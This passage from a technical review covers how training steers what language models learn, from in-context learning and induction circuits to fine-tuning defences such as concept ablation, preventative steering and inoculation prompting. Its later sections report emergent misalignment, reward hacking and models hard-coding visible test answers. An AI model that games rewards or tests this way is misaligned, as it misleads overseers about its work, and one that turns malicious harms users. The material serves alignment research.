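$$\mathcal{L} = \big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \kappa\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2.$$

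The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. Copying uses $a$, $b$ and $c$, while CIWL uses $d$, $b$ and $c$, so $b$ and $c$ stand for the shared second layer. The last term penalises keeping both $a$ and $d$, which compete for the first layer. The vector $d$ has 160 entries and the others have 20, which makes CIWL slower to learn. If $\mu$ is above zero, CIWL can bring the loss to zero but copying can't, and in simulations copying appears first and then disappears as $d$ catches up. If $\mu$ is zero, copying appears first and stays.

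This suggested that copying could be made to last by removing whatever made it slightly worse than the other strategy. In ordinary training, the input usually contained a different drawing of the query character. Singh and colleagues replaced it with an exact copy of the query drawing, which makes matching easier without changing what the network would have to memorise. ICL then persisted in the small transformer. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one, although the comparison run at that size had not completely lost ICL either.

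This is strong evidence of steering, because both strategies still fitted every training sequence and the intervention came from an explanation of the fading. The result may also be relevant to language, where a repeated word is usually exactly the same token. However, this sequence of events occurred in the two-layer networks only with one method of encoding position. Some versions with MLPs lost ICL and later regained it, so even a long run may not show which strategy a network will end up using.

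### Resetting the embeddings

In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) tried to control the balance directly. They focused on a stricter ability that they call structural in-context learning. For example, a reader of the sentence "the gluck is wug" can tell that "gluck" is a noun without knowing the word. To test a network for this ability, they replaced a word's embedding, the vector that represents it at the input, with random numbers.

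This ability faded even in models trained on ordinary text. In publicly released BERT models, probes could at first tell nouns from adjectives when both words had random embeddings, but fell to chance by the end of training. A probe might fail only because the information had changed form, but the language model Pythia-1.4B also lost the ability when completing arguments such as "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are …". With an unseen token in place of X, its accuracy rose early and then fell below chance, while its accuracy with ordinary letters became nearly perfect.

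For the steering experiment, Anand and colleagues trained a six-layer network on an artificial language of 10,000 nouns and adjectives. Given "dog is happy", the network had to answer the query "dog" with "happy dog dog" and the query "happy" with "happy happy happy". It therefore had to determine whether the query was a noun or an adjective, either from the word's position relative to "is" or from memory. One word in ten could be either, which limited memory alone to 95% accuracy.

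With ordinary training, the network lost the ability to handle unseen words, regardless of the word frequencies. When the frequencies were highly skewed ($\alpha = 1.5$), it also failed on rare words, but its overall accuracy stayed high because those words seldom appeared.

The researchers then used active forgetting, a method that Yihong Chen and co-authors had introduced to make it easier to add languages to a model. Every 1,000 steps, the method replaces all the embeddings with new random ones but doesn't reset the other weights. Memorising a word's type in its embedding therefore helps only until the next reset, and the rest of the network repeatedly has to process unfamiliar vectors. In temporary forgetting, Anand and colleagues' own variant, the resets stop after the first $N$ steps and the embeddings then train normally.

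| Training, with highly skewed frequencies | Common words | Rare words | Unseen words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | memory | accuracy near zero | fails |
| Active forgetting | context | accuracy near perfect | accuracy near perfect |
| Temporary forgetting | memory, if $N$ is suitable | accuracy near perfect | accuracy near perfect |

$N$ roughly controls how much the network relies on context rather than its weights. With a large $N$, it uses context even for common words, as it does under active forgetting, while with a small $N$ it only sometimes keeps the ability to handle unseen words. The researchers tuned the reset interval and $N$ for each set of word frequencies, so a first attempt on a new task might do less well. Temporary forgetting also worked on a version of Chan and colleagues' labelling task, where the network kept about 90% of its usual recall of common items. Increasing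 weight decay tenfold did little for rare or unseen words, although this kind of remedy had preserved ordinary ICL.

### Making a strategy last

These networks often learned to use context without any help and then lost the ability, so steering has to preserve the chosen mechanism as well as get the network to learn it. Active forgetting prevents this loss by intervening throughout training, but it also discards anything useful that the embeddings could store. Using identical drawings removes the rival strategy's advantage, so no further intervention should be necessary. Temporary forgetting works only if later training doesn't undo the mechanism learned in the first stage. Rare words probably help to preserve that mechanism, because the network sees each one too seldom to memorise it.

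Any claim that a mechanism lasts also depends on how long the model was trained. In Singh and colleagues' 2023 setting, ICL had not yet peaked at 500,000 steps, where the earlier experiments had stopped. Anand and colleagues report that the ability remains after the resets end, but much longer training could still remove it.

Later work gives a further reason for caution. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, trained transformers with 60 to 75 million parameters on logic problems and found that tokens left out of training became almost indistinguishable to the network. Each token has an output vector, which the network uses to calculate that token's probability. If tokens $i$ and $j$ never appear as answers, the researchers prove that one step of gradient descent with a weight penalty gives

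$$\lVert W_i' - W_j' \rVert \le (1 - \eta\lambda + \eta r^2 p)\,\lVert W_i - W_j \rVert,$$

where $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the two output vectors before the step and $W_i'$ and $W_j'$ after it. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, $r$ the largest possible length of the final hidden vector, and $p$ the highest probability that the network gives either token. As the network learns that these tokens never occur, $p$ approaches zero and the vectors move together.

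Resetting the embeddings separates them again, which may partly explain why active forgetting works. If so, the collapse should resume when the resets stop. The formula also shows that a stronger weight penalty speeds up the collapse, so a remedy that preserves ICL on familiar items could make unseen ones harder to tell apart. The collapse explains Anand and colleagues' main test less well, because newly drawn random embeddings are distinct from one another. In that test, the more likely problem is that trained embeddings had moved far from the random ones.

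Lazić and colleagues got models to reason reliably with unseen symbols by adding a direct route for copying input tokens to the output, using more varied symbols in training, and either freezing the embeddings or periodically resetting them during training. They also found signs of the collapse in Google's Gemma 3 models, which include 99 unused, reserved tokens. These tokens had similar embeddings, which were a poor starting point for fine-tuning.

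### Tests in larger language models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks, but Anand and colleagues took a first step beyond them with GPT-2 large. Resetting its embeddings would have destroyed much of what it had learned, so they fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text while replacing about 10% of the tokens with random vectors at each step, and restored the original embeddings afterwards. After 2,000 steps, its accuracy on the "All X are Y" arguments had risen from 2% to 92.7% when X was an unseen token. Accuracy with ordinary letters barely changed, from 93.3% to 92.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text left accuracy with the unseen token well below chance.

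The test compared only the probabilities of Y and Z, and every argument had the same form, so a model could succeed by repeating the last letter before "Therefore". The result is good evidence that an unfamiliar token no longer disrupted the model's answer, but weaker evidence that the model followed the argument.

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, tested whether useful context during training makes larger models rely less on memory. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Eight documents came before each question, and either none, four or all of them were about the right subject. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the correct answer, but worse without documents, and documents supporting a wrong answer misled them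 more often. The number of documents was always the same, so the effect came mainly from their content.

The researchers also trained new models with up to 750 million parameters on long books. Accuracy on short test questions was highest when the models trained on stretches of about 2,000 tokens, and fell with longer stretches. This is less direct evidence of a change in strategy, because models trained on shorter stretches may simply be better prepared for short questions. Uzunoglu and colleagues also found that informative context shifted training updates from the MLPs towards the attention layers. That agrees with the earlier experiments on weight penalties, which also linked memorised answers to the MLPs.

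*Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) reports that when a long input at test time contradicts what a model has memorised, the model becomes more likely to answer from memory as the input gets longer. A model trained to rely on context may therefore still answer from memory when given a long document.

None of these experiments follows the two strategies through the full training of a large model, so they don't show whether ICL eventually fades in such models. Further training can, however, damage how a model handles rare tokens. *A Deafening Silence* (2026), which covers models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, finds that when language models train on new text, much of what they forget is concentrated in the output vectors of tokens that are rare in that text. A small change to the optimiser prevented between 39% and 68% of this forgetting in seven stable settings. Repairing the vectors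 after training recovered less than 5%.

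## Induction circuits: forecasting when a mechanism will form

The copying strategy in the character-labelling experiments relied on an induction circuit. Language models trained on ordinary text also form induction circuits, usually quite suddenly. Researchers have studied this event more closely than the formation of almost any other mechanism, so it is a good test of whether they can forecast when a mechanism will form, or make it form sooner, later or not at all.

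### The circuit and its onset

An induction circuit continues sequences that have appeared before. If a text contains "the cat" and later "the", the circuit makes "cat" more likely as the next word. This takes two steps:

1. At "cat", a previous-token head in an early layer adds information about the preceding word, so the vector there now records that "the" came before it.
2. At the second "the", an induction head in a later layer attends to the position whose record matches the current word. That position holds "cat", and the head copies it to the output.

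To detect the circuit, researchers usually give a model a series of random tokens followed by the same series again. The tokens are random so that memorised phrases can't help the model predict them. During the repeat, an induction head attends strongly to the token that came after the current one the first time. Researchers call the strength of this attention the prefix-matching score.

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and co-authors found that induction heads form abruptly early in training, at the same time as models get better at using their context. Biderman and colleagues call this a success story for research on training, but they also cite later evidence that models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorise it. So even if we can forecast that the circuit will form, the finished model may not depend on it.

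### Prediction, intervention and design

Biderman and colleagues list three abilities as signs of progress: predicting how a model will turn out, intervening when a run is going wrong, and designing a procedure that gives a chosen result. Ideally, developers could make the prediction before training starts. They can already predict the loss beforehand from the model's size and the computing budget.

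Biderman and colleagues argue that each ability requires the ones before it. They treat all three as necessary but not sufficient signs of understanding. Someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a recipe by trying enough settings, without knowing why either worked.

### Re-weighting repeated tokens

Wang and Murfet attempted a small case of design in a language model with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads, and no MLPs. They used susceptibilities, the measurements behind their bracket experiments, to find the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit. In one scientific abstract, the strongest examples were rare biological terms, only from their second appearance onwards.

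They then trained new models with the loss on these tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four models for each weight. The text stayed the same, so a model with a weight of 0 still received the repeated phrases as input but was not trained to predict them.

A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Weights of 2 and 4 made them form earlier and gave them higher prefix-matching scores. Previous-token heads showed a similar pattern. Models with the normal weight usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

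The result with a weight of 0 isn't very surprising, because that weight removes most of the reward for having the circuit. The more useful finding is that the measurements identified the right tokens without a rule defining them. For this circuit, though, a simple rule that selects every repeated pair of tokens might work as well and would need far less computation. The method also predicted only the direction of each change, not the step at which the circuit would form, so it achieved only a modest form of design.

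### Forecasts from the data and the task

A forecast made before training has to use things the developer already knows, such as the data. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, start from the hypothesis that repeated pairs of tokens are essential for induction heads to form. They define two properties of a text. Let $R_U = 1$ when a token has already appeared in the context, and $R_B = 1$ when the token after it is also the same as last time. Then

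$$\text{frequency} = P(R_U), \qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{P(R_B)}{P(R_U)}.$$

In "the cat sat while the cat slept", two of the seven words, the second "the" and the second "cat", have appeared before. The frequency, which measures how often an induction circuit would have something to copy, is therefore 2/7. The second "the" is followed by "cat" again, but the second "cat" is followed by "slept" instead of "sat", so copying would be right half the time and the reliability is 1/2.

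The structure of the task also affects the timing. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) analyses a simplified transformer that has to find one relevant token in a sequence. At first, the model attends to the relevant token no more than to the others, so it gets only a weak signal about what to do with that token. As attention to the token grows, the signal improves and the model learns to use the token better, which makes training increase the attention further. This feedback produces a long plateau in the loss, followed by a sudden drop.

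Near the start of training, the equations are simple enough to give an estimate of how long the plateau will last. Longer sequences and inputs with more dimensions lengthen it. In experiments on small transformers, *The emergence of sparse attention* reports that the time of onset followed power laws that depended on the task, the architecture and the optimiser, and that repetition in the data could make onset much earlier. These forecasts give a typical time for a simple task, so they don't give the exact step at which the mechanism will form in a particular language model.

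### A sudden change can have a regular cause

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, studied the first half of the induction circuit on its own. Their network has one attention layer and must output, at each position, the token that came just before it. They describe its attention as a mixture of two patterns,

$$G = \hat c_1\,\frac{\mathbf{1}}{L} + \hat c_G\,\frac{G^*}{\sqrt L},$$

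where $L$ is the sequence length, $\mathbf{1}$ is a table of ones (equal attention to every token) and $G^*$ attends only to the previous token. The two coefficients show how much of each pattern the network uses.

The theory gives the most probable attention pattern, under a Bayesian posterior, for any amount of training data. With softmax, the usual way of turning attention scores into weights, two solutions can compete, one close to uniform attention and one close to correct copying. More data makes the copying solution more probable. In the main example, the most probable pattern jumped from near-uniform attention to copying at about 300 training sequences. With linear attention, which leaves out softmax, the network first began to attend to all tokens equally and then shifted gradually towards copying. Networks trained with Adam, a standard optimiser, also showed the transition.

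In this theory, the change happens abruptly, at an amount of data that the researchers can calculate. However, the theory concerns which solution is most probable for a dataset of a given size, and Lavie and colleagues distinguish this from whether an optimiser reaches that solution. Two networks trained on enough data could still make the change at different training steps.

There may also be an early signal inside the network. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) measured how close a small transformer's attention was to the best pattern for its task. This measure rose from near 0 to near 0.8 during training, starting while the loss was still flat. Pushing the attention towards or away from the best pattern changed the length of the plateau.

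### The same capability at different times

Language models of the same size can acquire a capability at very different times. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated series of digits, and a model counted as having the capability once the correct digit became its most likely output.

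The models learned the task at scattered points in training, and some of the smaller ones never did. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In one run that Baherwani describes in *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly*, the probability of the correct token rose to about 0.6 within a very short interval. Probability is continuous, so the jump did not come from scoring answers as either right or wrong.

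The researchers then took the attention patterns from the first saved copy of the model that could do the task and inserted them into the copy saved just before it. Doing this for up to 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance. For the digits, the model needed both a previous-token head and a copying head. This is good evidence that the earlier copy mainly lacked the right attention patterns and that the rest of it was nearly ready.

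Results on a synthetic task support the same explanation. Each output bit was the parity of three of the 16 input bits, so a one-layer transformer had to find the right three for each output. It learned the outputs in sudden jumps, and the order varied between seeds. When Baherwani and colleagues biased its attention towards the correct bits, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

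### A proposed rate law

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, tries to go further and date the onset in individual models. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, so its results need replication by others. It compares a circuit to a crystal forming in a cooling liquid, where small clusters keep appearing and dissolving until one is stable enough to grow. The proposed rate of formation is

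$$J = N \times \nu \times \sigma(c) \times e^{-\beta K} - D.$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $N$ | the number of places where the missing part could form, mainly attention heads that are not yet committed to other work |
| $\nu$ | how often training gives those places a chance to form it |
| $\sigma(c)$ | the push from the data, where $c$ is the share of the data that rewards the circuit; it is zero below a minimum share $c_0$ and grows as $(c-c_0)^{0.62}$ above it |
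| $e^{-\beta K}$ | the difficulty of getting $K$ parts to line up at the same time |
| $D$ | the rate at which partly formed or finished circuits break down |

The exponential term is based on the same idea as hidden parity, where finding all but one of the relevant bits gives no benefit. In Dong's parity experiments, adding one more part made learning at least 11 times slower. Learning time depended on the number of missing parts. Networks that lacked three parts took between about 4,600 and 6,200 steps, whether the complete circuit had three, four or five.

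In real language models, the difficulty seems much smaller. Dong estimates $\beta$ at about 0.23 for Pythia, so each extra part lengthens the wait by only about 26%. This is probably because the parts of a real circuit are often useful by themselves. A previous-token head can form before any induction head exists to use it, which leaves only the induction head to learn.

### Dating the onset

The formula also gives a way to forecast the complete circuit from the arrival of its first part. If the other terms are the same for both, the ratio of the two average waiting times is

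$$\frac{t_{\text{circuit}}}{t_{\text{first part}}} = e^{\beta(K-1)}.$$

Dong fitted this ratio on five Pythia models and got 1.241. If the previous-token head appears at step 800, for example, the induction head should appear at about step 993.

Dong then fixed the number and tested it on six other models. All six forecasts were within 25% of the measured onset, with a median error of 5%. A cruder version, which used a single attention score from step 512 of 143,000, had a median error of 12.8%. OLMo-1B, from a different model family, had a ratio of 1.244.

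The results are encouraging, but the 5% figure probably overstates the forecasts' precision. Five of the six test models were versions of Pythia trained on data with duplicates removed, so they were very similar to the models used for fitting. A forecast that gave every model the average onset of those five might also have done well, but Dong doesn't report that comparison.

The timing measurements are also coarse. Pythia's developers saved copies of the models at steps 512 and 1,000 but none in between. Dong's figures imply that, in the larger models, the previous-token head appears at around step 640 and the induction circuit forms at roughly step 800, so Dong had to estimate both times by interpolation. Other reasonable ways of interpolating gave median errors between 4.4% and 13.0%.

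A ratio of 1.24 is also weak evidence for the exponential formula, because it would fit a simpler account in which the second head needs the first and forms soon after it. Dong acknowledges that exponential, power-law and straight-line fits are indistinguishable over the two to four parts measured directly.

The physical interpretation depends on an assumption called mixing, which nobody has proved for transformers. Under this assumption, random variation in training explores the available states thoroughly enough before the circuit forms that the chance of forming it stabilizes. The wait should then be memoryless, meaning that a network that has trained for a long time without forming the circuit is no more likely to form it in the next hundred steps than one that has just started. Dong found nearly memoryless waits in the hardest of the small synthetic tasks, which the paper notes is consistent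 with the assumption but doesn't prove it. The language models in the study came from two families and had at most 1.4 billion parameters.

### A minimum share of data, and a deadline

Dong also tried to control the onset by mixing passages of repeated tokens into plain text. According to the abstract, the circuit formed in 10 of 10 runs above a minimum share of such passages and in 0 of 12 below it, but these figures come from different experiments. The ten runs switched at a chosen step to a mix well suited to the circuit. The twelve come from a finer test on a 70-million-parameter model, where the circuit never formed at shares up to 26% but formed in four of five runs at 28%. Even this smaller comparison is strong, since a split that extreme would occur by chance only about once in 500 tries.

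The minimum was lower for larger models, falling to about 17% at 410 million parameters. This minimum can't apply directly to ordinary pretraining, because the public Pythia models formed induction heads without any added passages. Dong says the experiments processed far fewer tokens per step than ordinary pretraining. But the paper also claims that the minimum doesn't depend on batch size, based on a test whose largest batch was eight times the smallest. Either that claim fails for much larger batches or something else about ordinary pretraining makes the circuit easier to form.

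In another experiment, Dong trained the smallest of these models on plain text first and added the repeated passages later. With repeated passages from the start, the circuit formed after about 506 steps. When they were added after 600 or 1,200 steps of plain text, it formed about 1,110 steps after the switch. When they were added after 3,600 steps, it had still not formed 4,400 steps after the switch. The estimated deadline for the switch was about 3,200 steps for this model, more than 6,000 for one with 160 million parameters and more than 8,000 for one with 410 million.

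The deadline applies only to a given mix of data, since a model that had missed it could still form the circuit when the share of repeated passages was raised above roughly 70%. In six models past the deadline, resetting the weights that determine where the heads attend restored the ability to form the circuit every time. Resetting the weights that determine what the heads pass on never restored it, nor did continuing to train without a reset. This supports Dong's explanation that the heads had become stuck in other patterns of attention.

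The loss on new text fell smoothly throughout the delay, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the deadline. Most of these comparisons used two to six runs, enough to show the large effects but not to determine the exact deadlines.

### Random between runs, predictable within a run

Dong presents the forecasts as a "direct counterexample" to two other papers. According to Dong, Lavie and colleagues conclude that the onset is "intrinsically unpredictable" with softmax attention, and Baherwani and colleagues conclude that its timing depends randomly on the starting weights.

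The first description doesn't match Lavie and colleagues' own summary, in which they claim to explain why the change is abrupt and to identify how much data it requires. That makes their theory closer to a forecast than to an argument against forecasting. They do worry that capabilities might appear without warning, but they raise this as a reason to look for early signals.

Baherwani and colleagues show that timing varies with the seed, which is compatible with Dong's results. Before training starts, a developer who knows only a model's size can at best estimate how likely it is to learn something by a given step. Once the previous-token head has formed in a particular run, a more precise forecast for that run may become possible. But this forecast would come late, because with a ratio of 1.24, four fifths of the wait is over when that head appears.

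The 50 Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues used would test Dong's ratio better than the six held-out models. If the ratio still worked for seeds that learned unusually early or late, that would be good evidence that the first head carries information about its own run. More closely spaced checkpoints from early in training would make the test more precise.

### When a mechanism forms, and which one

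All of these forecasts concern a mechanism the researchers had already identified. Predicting which of several algorithms a network will learn is a different problem, and one of Dong's experiments shows how easily the two can be confused.

In that experiment, small transformers had to output the sum of the previous $K$ tokens, wrapping around at 64. Dong expected each additional token to make the task much slower to learn, and by that reasoning six tokens should have taken about 300,000 steps. Instead, the networks took 300 steps for two tokens, 1,738 for three, 1,175 for four, 938 for five and 962 for six.

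The networks had found a shortcut. When two sums appear in a row, most of their terms are the same, so

$$s_t = 2s_{t-1} - x_{t-K-1},$$

where $s_t$ is the new sum, $s_{t-1}$ the one before it and $x_{t-K-1}$ the token that has dropped out. This requires looking at only two tokens, however large $K$ is. Dong tested the networks at positions where the previous token was not a sum, so that the shortcut gave the wrong answer. With two tokens, the networks were almost as accurate there as elsewhere. With three or more, their accuracy collapsed. Dong withdrew the measurements for three or more tokens as evidence about the difficulty of adding parts.

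Timing can instead be hard to predict even when the mechanism is not. In the parity task of Baherwani and colleagues, different seeds moved towards the same correct attention pattern but learned the outputs at different times.

A forecast of which algorithm a network will learn may have to be a probability. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, propose that some sudden improvements between model sizes come from gradual changes in the odds of two outcomes. Suppose every network scores either about 20% or about 90% on some test, and larger networks are more likely to get the high score. Someone who trains one network of each size may see a sudden jump, even though the odds changed smoothly. On tests of length generalisation, multiple-choice questions and grammar, Zhao and colleagues found that the trend could be smooth or sudden depending on the seed.

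To improve on those odds for a particular run, researchers would need an early sign that is specific to one of the candidate algorithms. In the permutation task, the sign would have to distinguish networks that will learn AA from those that will learn PAA. A component that both algorithms use wouldn't distinguish them. For example, in the small transformers that switched from copying to recall, both strategies used the same second layer, so its formation could show that an answer was coming but not which strategy would produce it.

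## Fine-tuned language models: steering what is learned from flawed training data

Developers often fine-tune a finished language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. Those examples can fit both a lesson the developers want the model to learn and one they don't. For instance, programs written to pass a few visible tests may teach a model to program well or to cheat on tests. Nobody can write down either lesson as a series of steps, so developers can't use a loss that prescribes an algorithm. Researchers have tried other ways to steer what the model learns, and mostly judge these methods by how the model behaves on new inputs.

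### Emergent misalignment as a test bed

In 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned language models to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code. The models also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Both a narrow lesson (write insecure code) and a broad one (be malicious) fit the training data, and questions about other subjects help show which one a model learned.

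In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. Another language model scored the fine-tuned model's answers to general questions from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The original model gave misaligned answers 0.08% of the time, and the fine-tuned models did so 4% to 26% of the time, depending on the dataset.

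Fine-tuning can make a model broadly misaligned even when narrow misalignment would be enough to fit the training data. Kaczér and colleagues cite an explanation by Soligo and co-authors, who found that broad misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than narrow misalignment and is a more stable solution.

A method can do well on this test by stopping the model from learning much. One common method adds a KL penalty, which grows as the model's outputs move away from the original model's. It cut emergent misalignment by more than 90% on all four datasets. But when Kaczér and colleagues tried to teach a model arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped, the model with the penalty got at most 1% of the answers right, compared with 30 to 38% after ordinary fine-tuning.

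In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) therefore used data with a wanted trait that should also carry over to new inputs. For one of their nine setups, they translated reckless advice about extreme sports into French. A good method had to produce a model that answers all kinds of questions in French but isn't misaligned.

### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and co-authors introduced in 2025, blocks the unwanted lesson inside the network. The researchers first find directions in the hidden activations that represent the unwanted concept. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 along those directions, the method replaces each activation $h$ during training with

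$$\tilde h = h - UU^{\top}h,$$

which removes everything along those directions and leaves the rest unchanged. The gradient passes through the same projection on its way back, so it has no component along the removed directions. Training therefore can't lower the loss by making the activations at that point represent more of the concept. When training ends, the developers stop removing the directions.

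CAFT blocks only the directions that researchers have found, so a model that can represent the concept in another way may still learn the unwanted lesson. Riché and colleagues compared methods across five model families. Among the four existing methods, preventative steering and inoculation prompting had better average trade-offs than CAFT and the KL penalty. The researchers measured how often each trait appeared in the models' answers, which doesn't show whether CAFT did worse because the models had used other directions.

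### Adding the concept instead

Preventative steering, from Runjin Chen and co-authors (2025), does the opposite. It begins with a persona vector, a direction associated with a trait such as being evil or sycophantic (agreeing with users to please them). To find it, the researchers collect answers that show the trait and answers that show its opposite, and subtract one average activation from the other:

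$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{opposite}}.$$

During fine-tuning, they add this vector to the activations at one layer,

$$\tilde h = h + \epsilon v,$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the strength, and they remove it when training ends.

An example with invented numbers shows why this might work. Suppose the training answers are most likely when the activation along $v$ is 3, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning would raise the activation to 3. If the researchers add 3 during training, training leaves the model's own contribution at 0. If they add 5, training lowers the model's own contribution to $-2$, and once they remove the vector, the model expresses less of the trait than it did before training.

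Kaczér and colleagues found that preventative steering reduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B by an average of 96.6%. However, the model also learned less of the narrow behavior it was being trained on. After training on bad legal advice, for example, it gave misaligned answers to new legal questions 3.9% of the time, compared with 22.7% without steering. Blocking bad legal advice is harmless, but the result suggests that the method might also block useful learning.

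Adding a persona vector during training failed badly in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for its own answers. Ordinary training raised a smaller model's accuracy on mathematics questions from 66% to 91%. With an evil persona vector, accuracy stayed at 66% at a low strength and fell to 38% at a higher one. One likely reason is that the vector also changes the answers the model learns from.

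Preventative steering can also change behaviour that it doesn't target. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on answers containing invented facts while adding a hallucination vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of harmful requests on one safety test fell from 72% to 4% at the highest steering strength, while the hallucination score remained at 77%. The training data had probably made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests, so the steering may have mainly undone this damage. With a sycophancy vector, Llama-3.1-8B became less safe on one test (8.2% to 11.9%) and slightly safer on another (8.5% to about 6.5%). Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes may be noise, but the large ones did not show up in general knowledge scores.

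### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Two groups developed inoculation prompting at about the same time in 2025 and agreed on the name. Researchers give the model an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, but leave the answers unchanged. They fine-tune the model on this data and then use it without the instruction.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model carried both habits over to unrelated questions. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect.

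The closest match to the star-and-moon task comes from the other group. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance were all rated 3 or 4 and the others 0, 1 or 2, so the model could partly rely on this pattern. The test data reversed it. Ordinary fine-tuning greatly reduced test accuracy, but the best inoculation prompt, which described the false pattern, restored most of it. Prompts that made the same claim about food or shoe size worked much worse, so the improvement did not come from just changing the prompt between training and testing.

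Wichers and colleagues also trained a base model, Qwen-2-7B, entirely on programs that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model wrote correct programs more often than before training. It had probably learned to follow instructions and write valid Python from the examples of cheating.

To reduce emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unusual tastes in art and music. The last dataset contains nothing harmful, but training on it makes models misaligned. The prompt greatly reduced misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset.

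Their controls suggest that the prompt's meaning matters. A prompt about writing code that didn't mention errors had no protective effect, even though its wording was very similar to one that worked. In another experiment, they first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The effect was weaker in a similar test with a character called Alice, who writes in capitals.

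Wichers and colleagues found that a prompt usually protects better if it strongly elicits the unwanted behaviour before training. In the four cases where this held, the correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. But small changes in wording could matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, while the same sentence beginning with "Respond" was much less effective.

### The test in Anthropic's reinforcement learning

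In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic tested inoculation in the company's production reinforcement learning. The problem was reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the task properly. Learning to reward hack can make a model misaligned more generally. An inoculation prompt here can state that reward hacking is allowed. According to Riché and colleagues, inoculation reduced the resulting misalignment by 75 to 90%.

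This is evidence that the method can work outside small fine-tuning experiments, and *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that developers now use it for frontier models. But the figure measures behaviour, not what changed inside the model. In reinforcement learning, a prompt that permits cheating can also make the model try to cheat more often.

### Comparisons between the methods

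Kaczér and colleagues compared preventative steering and inoculation with a third approach, mixing 5% extra, harmless examples into the training data. They chose examples whose answers were much less likely under already misaligned models than under the original model, and left out refusals. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, and each figure comes from a single run.

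| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Code | Law | Medicine | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.01 | 25.29 | 19.75 | 26.25 |
| Preventative steering | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.75 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.92 | 16.46 | 9.75 | 17.88 |
| Selected harmless examples | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.48 | 1.26 |

They recommend the selected examples because these did nearly as well as steering but didn't interfere with the narrow lesson. Inoculation was much weaker here than in Tan and colleagues' experiments on GPT-4.1, though it did better on a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

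Other comparisons give different rankings. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained models on openly evil answers, then scored from 0 to 100 how evil their later answers were. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.9 with inoculation and 55.8 with preventative steering. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, mixing in examples where the model describes itself worked better on GPT-4.1 than inoculation or ordinary harmless data, though it needed up to 50% more training examples.

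Part of the disagreement comes from how strongly researchers apply each method. Grant and colleagues therefore also measured how much each method interfered with a harmless habit in the same training answers, writing in capitals. At strengths where the model still learned about half of the habit, both methods protected Qwen2.5-7B about equally well, with scores of 31.6 for inoculation and 33.3 for steering, compared with 91.7 for no defence. Stronger versions of both gave almost complete protection but also prevented the model from learning to write in capitals.

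### What happens to the training signal

The two methods look similar, since both supply the unwanted trait during training. A common explanation is that they "explain away" the trait, so that the weights have less left to learn. Grant and colleagues tested this by measuring the gradient as well as the finished models' behaviour. For each training example, they calculated

$$C = \cos\!\left(-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h},\, v\right),$$

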